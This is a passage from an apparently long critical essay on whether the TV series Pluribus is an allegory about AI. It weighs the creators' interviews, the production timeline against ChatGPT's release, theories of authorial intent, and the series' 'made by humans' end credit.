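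The Intrinsic Perspective finds the conformity in the first episode, before the virus arrives. Carol is already sick of fans who all love the same things, and when they ask online who inspired her hero, she says George Clooney because it's "safer". In this reading, the Others exaggerate how people already behave toward one another, and no machine is needed to explain them. This competes with the AI reading more directly than the other alternatives do, because it changes what Carol is afraid of. Someone afraid of an AI assistant can turn to other people for company, but Carol was tired of other people before any of them joined the Others.

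## What Gilligan and his colleagues say, and the "made by humans" credit

Interviewers have asked the people who made *Pluribus* about many of these readings, and news reports often turn their answers about AI into a flat denial. According to The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer in Pluribus*, for example, Gilligan has "sworn" that the series isn't about AI. Most of what he has said is narrower, and concerns what was on his mind when he thought of the story.

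### What they deny and what they grant

In early November 2025, Gilligan told Polygon that he hadn't been thinking about AI because he came up with the series eight or ten years earlier. He added that he wasn't telling people who saw AI in it that they were wrong. He gave Variety a similar answer that week. Gizmodo's *'Pluribus' May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless* links his reluctance to explain the series to *Breaking Bad*, because he regrets telling viewers what things in that show meant. He now follows advice the director Michael Mann gave him in 2002, to tell a good story and leave the theme to the audience.

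Gilligan gave his fullest answer in a London interview later that month, published in Esquire UK and then in Esquire Singapore as *Vince Gilligan Talks About His Four-Season Plan for Pluribus* (2026). He repeated that the idea was older than ChatGPT, but agreed when the interviewer suggested that he must have noticed the resemblance once everyone was talking about AI. He said that ChatGPT had appalled him and that he had probably thought there was "some resonance with this show." He was still making the show when ChatGPT came out, so AI may have been on his mind for part of the writing even if it played no part in the idea.

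Gordon Smith conceded more. He wrote and directed "Grenade", the episode with the most chatbot-like scenes. Looper quotes him telling The Hollywood Reporter that there are things about AI that "resonate with how the Others operate", and that he didn't expect people to stop suspecting the makers of an anti-AI message. Looper also reports that Smith considers the theory inaccurate, but he doesn't go that far in the words it quotes. He objects to giving the series any single meaning. In a longer extract in Milici's *Pluribus writer says he has no plans to reveal what the sci-fi*, he says that if he called the series a metaphor about not using your phone, nobody would need to watch it. He expects some supporters of AI to feel attacked by the series and others to feel supported.

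This tolerance tells us very little about the AI reading, because the writers seem reluctant to reject any reading. In December 2025, Phillipson asked Gilligan, Smith and their fellow writer Alison Tatlock about misinterpretations, and Gilligan couldn't think of one (*Why Vince Gilligan won't shut down your Pluribus theories*, 2025). Smith mentioned a viewer who had compared the series to the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and both men cheerfully found some merit in the comparison. Smith's remark about how the Others operate is better evidence, because he volunteered a specific likeness.

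Seehorn told Deadline that she hadn't thought about AI while playing Carol and was taken aback when journalists raised it, according to Esquire Singapore's *Was Pluribus About AI?* (August 2026). She sees the point now, since the Others have all information and wisdom in one place. But she tries not to think about themes when she acts, and says Gilligan doesn't write in themes. She was also enthusiastic about a journalist's suggestion that the series is about depression, in which people telling you to cheer up might as well be speaking a foreign language.

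Gilligan came closest to connecting AI and the series himself in another Deadline interview, from the week of the premiere. *Pluribus content warning makes sense after Breaking Bad creator's AI comments* (Tilly, 2025) reproduces the passage. Gilligan complains that companies advertise AI as a way to avoid writing your own essays, learning to draw or reading a map. He says people who let a machine do those things lose part of themselves: "You're losing an agency, to use a word from Pluribus." His use of the series' word shows that he thinks AI and the Others threaten the same thing, though he was answering a question about AI and didn't say that the series is about it. The errands the Others keep doing for Carol would fit his list.

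Gilligan seems to have said little more on the subject in 2026. At the South by Southwest festival in March, he said he worried about AI and about one company owning everything, but he didn't say that *Pluribus* was about either. He stressed that joining the Others is a real temptation. He said that nobody wants to be a zombie, but that a viewer might reasonably wonder whether the Others are better off.

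### Where the Others' helpfulness came from

Gilligan's account of the story's origins explains the Others' eagerness to please without reference to AI. The story began with a man whom everyone in the world suddenly adored, an idea Gilligan had while working on *Better Call Saul*. He later rewrote the man as a woman, for Seehorn, and developed the idea of the hive mind. According to The Verge's *Pluribus' Vince Gilligan on making shows that 'attract really smart viewers'*, he hadn't set out to write science fiction but could find no other way to explain what happens.

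Gilligan told Esquire that if everyone on Earth suddenly became telepathic, he would expect people to go mad and kill each other within half an hour. The virus therefore had to make them content with one another. The Others' love for Carol also keeps the plot going, because one woman opposing seven billion people who disliked her wouldn't last long.

These are good reasons for a writer to make the Others kind, and they would be just as good if chatbots didn't exist. But they don't account for finer details of the Others' manner, such as Zosia's explanation of the word "vodka" or the apology at the hospital, because a hive mind could be loving without behaving that way.

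In Creative Screenwriting's *In Conversation with Writer Gordon Smith*, Smith says the premise also came partly from Gilligan's thinking about political division and about the promise, 30 years ago, that the internet would connect everyone and let them share their strengths. Gilligan once described *Pluribus* as a show about how to accept change. If any technology influenced the premise, it was probably the internet. That may be part of why the AI comparison works so well, since language models learn largely from internet text.

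### What the dates prove

Gilligan's main argument is that the idea came first. Even Siegler, who argues for the AI reading, admits that the timeline may be a problem for it. The relevant dates are these:

- Around 2015 to 2017, Gilligan has the idea. He is still working out the plot when the pandemic begins in 2020, and worries that people will take it for a Covid show.
- By the summer of 2022 he has two finished scripts. Smith told Creative Screenwriting that Gilligan took them to Sony, the studio, as a possible limited series, and that several *Better Call Saul* writers met that summer to discuss how it could run longer.
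- On September 22, 2022, Apple orders two seasons. At least eight networks had lined up to hear the pitch and read the script, according to AppleInsider's *'Breaking Bad' creator signs series deal with Apple TV+*.
- On November 30, 2022, OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- In May 2023, Hollywood's writers go on strike. The title of an article by Coyle (2023), *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike*, gives one of the causes. The strike interrupts the *Pluribus* writers, and during it Gilligan calls "AI" the two scariest letters in the business, in the podcast interview that August (2023) published as *Scriptnotes, Episode 598*.
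- In October 2023 the writers return, with the last two episodes of the season unfinished.
- From February to September 2024, the crew films the season in Albuquerque and abroad.

The dates support Gilligan about the premise and show that he did not invent the Others in response to ChatGPT. He told Esquire that he sold the series with scripts for the first two episodes, so he had written those before ChatGPT existed. Those scripts introduce Zosia, the Others' constant offers of help, Koumba's life on Air Force One and the plan to convert the immune.

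They don't quite prove that Gilligan wasn't thinking of AI at all. Apple introduced its voice assistant, Siri, in 2011 and Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014, so a writer in 2016 could easily have based a hive mind on an obliging machine. We have to rely on Gilligan's word that he didn't, but there is no good reason to doubt it, since he dislikes AI so much that he would lose little by admitting he had written a satire of it.

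We can infer less from the dates about the other seven episodes. Gizmodo reports that Gilligan thought up and wrote the show before ChatGPT became prominent, which can't be true of the whole season. The grenade, the vodka and the apology are in the third episode, and Larry's praise of Carol's novels is in the fourth. The writers may have discussed some of this in the summer of 2022. But ChatGPT was available for the last five months before the strike, and by then writers were worried enough about AI to demand contract rules on it.

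The end of the season is clearer. The Playlist's *Vince Gilligan Hints That His "Fun And Different" New Series With Rhea* quotes an October 2023 Variety interview in which Gilligan said the writers had nearly finished "breaking" the season when the strike began. Breaking an episode means working out its plot, scene by scene, on index cards. They still had to finish breaking the eighth episode and start on the ninth. In August's podcast, Gilligan calls breaking the hard part and writing the easy part, so these two episodes needed much more than polish. The finale changed again later, when notes from Apple and Sony executives led to the ending with the atom bomb.

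In that same Variety interview, Gilligan attacked AI at length. The Daily Wire's *'Breaking Bad' Creator Vince Gilligan Calls AI Technology 'A Plagiarism Machine'* quotes him saying that ChatGPT had at first "scared the living hell out of me" because he didn't want to live in a world that left creativity to machines. He had since decided that it understood its writing about as well as a toaster understands toast. So he was already publicly angry about AI when he and his colleagues plotted the discovery about Carol's frozen eggs and at least part of her romance with Zosia. Some influence is possible, perhaps even likely, but no one involved has attributed a scene or a line to it.

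It is also unclear whether chatbots influenced the actors who play the Others, whose even, pleasant tone accounts for much of the resemblance. They performed those scenes in 2024, when millions of people were using AI assistants. Seehorn's statement that she never thought of AI applies only to her own performance, and she plays the one major character in Albuquerque who doesn't talk like a chatbot.

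However, the writers can't have intended one popular comparison. In autumn 2025, viewers likened *Pluribus* to the notoriously flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that April, seven months after filming ended.

### Whether the author's intention settles it

Critics have long disagreed about how much an author's stated intentions matter. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They imagined writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line about mermaids alludes to John Donne, and said his reply would not settle the critical question. E. D. Hirsch replied in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that without the author's meaning there is no way to tell a right interpretation from a wrong one. But he distinguished a work's meaning, which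 the author fixes, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to a reader's own concerns and can change over time. Hirsch's distinction allows AI to be part of the significance of *Pluribus* without being part of its meaning. Wimsatt and Beardsley would judge the AI reading by what is in the episodes rather than by Gilligan's interviews.

Hirsch's position is harder to apply to television because a series has several authors. Gilligan told August that he wants a writers' room to work as almost "one brain", and that it is going best when nobody remembers who thought of what. We can't infer what everyone in that room was thinking in 2023 from his memory of what he was thinking in 2016.

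### "This show was made by humans"

That sentence appears in the end credits of every episode. GamesRadar+'s *Breaking Bad creator's new sci-fi show Pluribus has a made by humans disclaimer* reports that it is at the very bottom of a screen of miscellaneous thanks, after a note about the safety of the animals on set. The placement is a good joke because it makes human authorship look like one more thing a production has to certify.

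Gilligan made his reasons clear when Variety raised the subject in November 2025. He said "I hate AI" and called it the world's most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine. SlashFilm's *Why Pluribus Creator Vince Gilligan Included An Anti-AI Message In The End Credits* reports more of the interview, in which he compared AI's output to a cow chewing its cud and accused the billionaires behind it of "selling a bag of vapor." Seehorn said no agency should represent Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress."

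His objections to AI aren't entirely consistent. If AI is vapor, it shouldn't be much of a threat to writers, yet he told Rolling Stone that AI is what's most likely to wake him in a cold sweat at three in the morning. In that interview, which also appears in Rolling Stone India's *'I Was Nervous About Leaving the Heisenberg Universe'*, he reassures himself that people will always want stories by other people. He was milder with Deadline, and 9to5Mac's *Vince Gilligan wants you to know that Pluribus was 'made by humans'* quotes him as saying "sure there's a place for AI", though not as a replacement for creative work. He consistently says that AI companies take what people have made, recombine it and use it to put those people out of work.

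He has also said that if he wrote about AI, he would write about a machine that becomes conscious and whose owners make money from it against its will, which he regards as slavery. He told Variety that this story had "been done to death". *Pluribus* has little in common with it, since nobody owns the Others or forces them to serve.

The credit is more awkward for Apple, which released the series and also sells AI features. Apple Intelligence, introduced in 2024, can rewrite emails and generate pictures, and Gilligan complained to Deadline about products that do this kind of thing. Apple evidently didn't mind the line enough to remove it, but that doesn't make the credit company policy, and treating it as Apple's opinion of AI would be a stretch.

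The credit is vague as a factual claim. It doesn't mention AI, and in the literal sense people also made every film that has used AI. Viewers generally take it to mean that the production didn't use generative AI, but it doesn't specify which tools count or which stages of the work it covers. Visual effects and sound software often uses machine learning for routine jobs such as separating an actor from the background or removing noise. Gilligan has said that he has never used ChatGPT, but neither he nor Apple seems to have published a list of what the production ruled out or said whether the rule applied to outside contractors.

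The A.V. Club mentions *The Brutalist*, a 2024 film whose makers faced a backlash when it emerged that they had used AI to adjust some of Adrien Brody's Hungarian dialogue. Brody still gave the performance, and people still wrote, shot and edited the film. Some viewers would accept "made by humans" as a description of it and others would call that a lie, and the wording of the *Pluribus* credit doesn't settle who would be right.

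Other labels are more specific. Gizmodo compares the line to the one in *Heretic*, a 2024 horror film, but the makers of *Heretic* stated that they had used no generative AI, a claim that names the technology and that a single counterexample would disprove. The Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, went further in 2025 with its "Human Authored" mark for books, which requires that people wrote the text but lets them use AI for minor help such as checking spelling and grammar. The contract that ended the 2023 strike prevents AI from writing or rewriting scripts, as Erskine explains in *Breaking Bad creator Vince Gilligan calls AI a 'plagiarism machine'*. It still lets writers use AI tools if the company agrees, so Gilligan's blanket refusal is stricter than anything his union requires.

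Milici notes that the credit led some viewers to decide that the series is about AI. The credit is weak evidence for that reading, because Gilligan could have ended a crime drama with the same sentence and meant the same thing. It is also an odd slogan for a story in which the danger comes from people. The Others have human bodies and memories, so they could truthfully put "made by humans" on everything they produce.
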